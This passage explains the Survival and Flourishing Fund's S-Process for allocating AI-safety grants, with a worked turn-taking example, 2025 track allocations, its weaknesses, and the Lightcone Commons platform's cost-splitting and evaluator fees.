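Suppose one recommender from each camp has $2 million to allocate among P, Q and R, and they take turns giving $1 million. Each camp values a project's first million at what it expects from the project, and a second million at a third of that. The first camp starts by funding P and the second funds Q, each valuing its choice at 9. The first camp then gives $1 million to R, which it values at 4, because a second million for P would be worth only 3. The second camp also values R at 4, but R already has its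 first million, so the second camp gives another $1 million to Q. Both camps' favourites get money without either camp having to persuade the other.

Recommenders who take turns don't need to share a goal or a threat model, and each can apply a different success criterion. The theorems about averaging didn't specify how much weight each expert should have, but here the funder sets the weights directly and can see their effects. The commenter Larks notes that recommenders also have less incentive to be dishonest than in other systems.

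The fund does not present the result as a consensus. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that its grants do not represent the group's average opinion. Since 2024 it has also included an artificial recommender whose figures are the average of everyone else's. The grants from 2025 show how much the sources of support can differ:

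| Recipient, in thousands of dollars | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Artificial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 |
| SecureDNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | 0 | 0 | 195 | 0 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 |

A committee that required broad support might have funded FAR AI and rejected some of the others. But a recommender may give zero to a good project that someone else has already funded. MIRI's $46,000 from the Main Track may also reflect conflicts of interest, since two of that track's six recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI.

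The choice of recommenders matters a great deal under this method. MIRI received a recommendation of $54,000 in 2024 and $1.607 million in 2025, about 30 times as much, although most of the larger sum depended on MIRI raising matching donations. MIRI's plans and needs may have changed between the rounds, but some of the recommenders had also changed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that recommenders change from round to round and may have different opinions.

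A single enthusiastic recommender can also get a bad project funded. If each of 12 recommenders independently had a 5 per cent chance of badly overrating a worthless proposal, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. Discussion should catch some of these errors, and Tallinn can still refuse to pay. Recommenders can also publicly disown a grant, as two did in 2025 with a $667,000 grant to Ovelle Bio. But according to Larks, they can stop a grant they oppose only by persuading its supporter. This is a worse problem for alignment research that may increase one danger while reducing another, because those who expect harm cannot offset the supporter's enthusiasm.

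A full round takes six to eight months. The fund reduces the delay with "speculation grants", which are smaller awards that trusted individuals approve in advance. Most recipients get them within a month of approval.

Lightcone Commons has opened a similar method to many funders at once. Its developers had worked on the fund's algorithms with Andrew Critch, who once rated ten research areas using a single threat model. Funders can see all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit money. They choose which evaluators to follow, if any, and can simulate where their money would go. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one is distributing $3 million and the other $1 million, they would pay $300,000 and $100,000 of a $400,000 grant.

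This helps funders coordinate more directly than a ranking could, because each can see what the others intend to support. In *introducing lightcone commons*, one of the platform's evaluators expected the first round to distribute about $20 million, and those grants have since been decided. Funders pay an extra 5 per cent in fees. Evaluators receive 2 per cent of whatever funders allocate on their advice, which compensates them for difficult work but also gives them a reason to recommend what funders already like.
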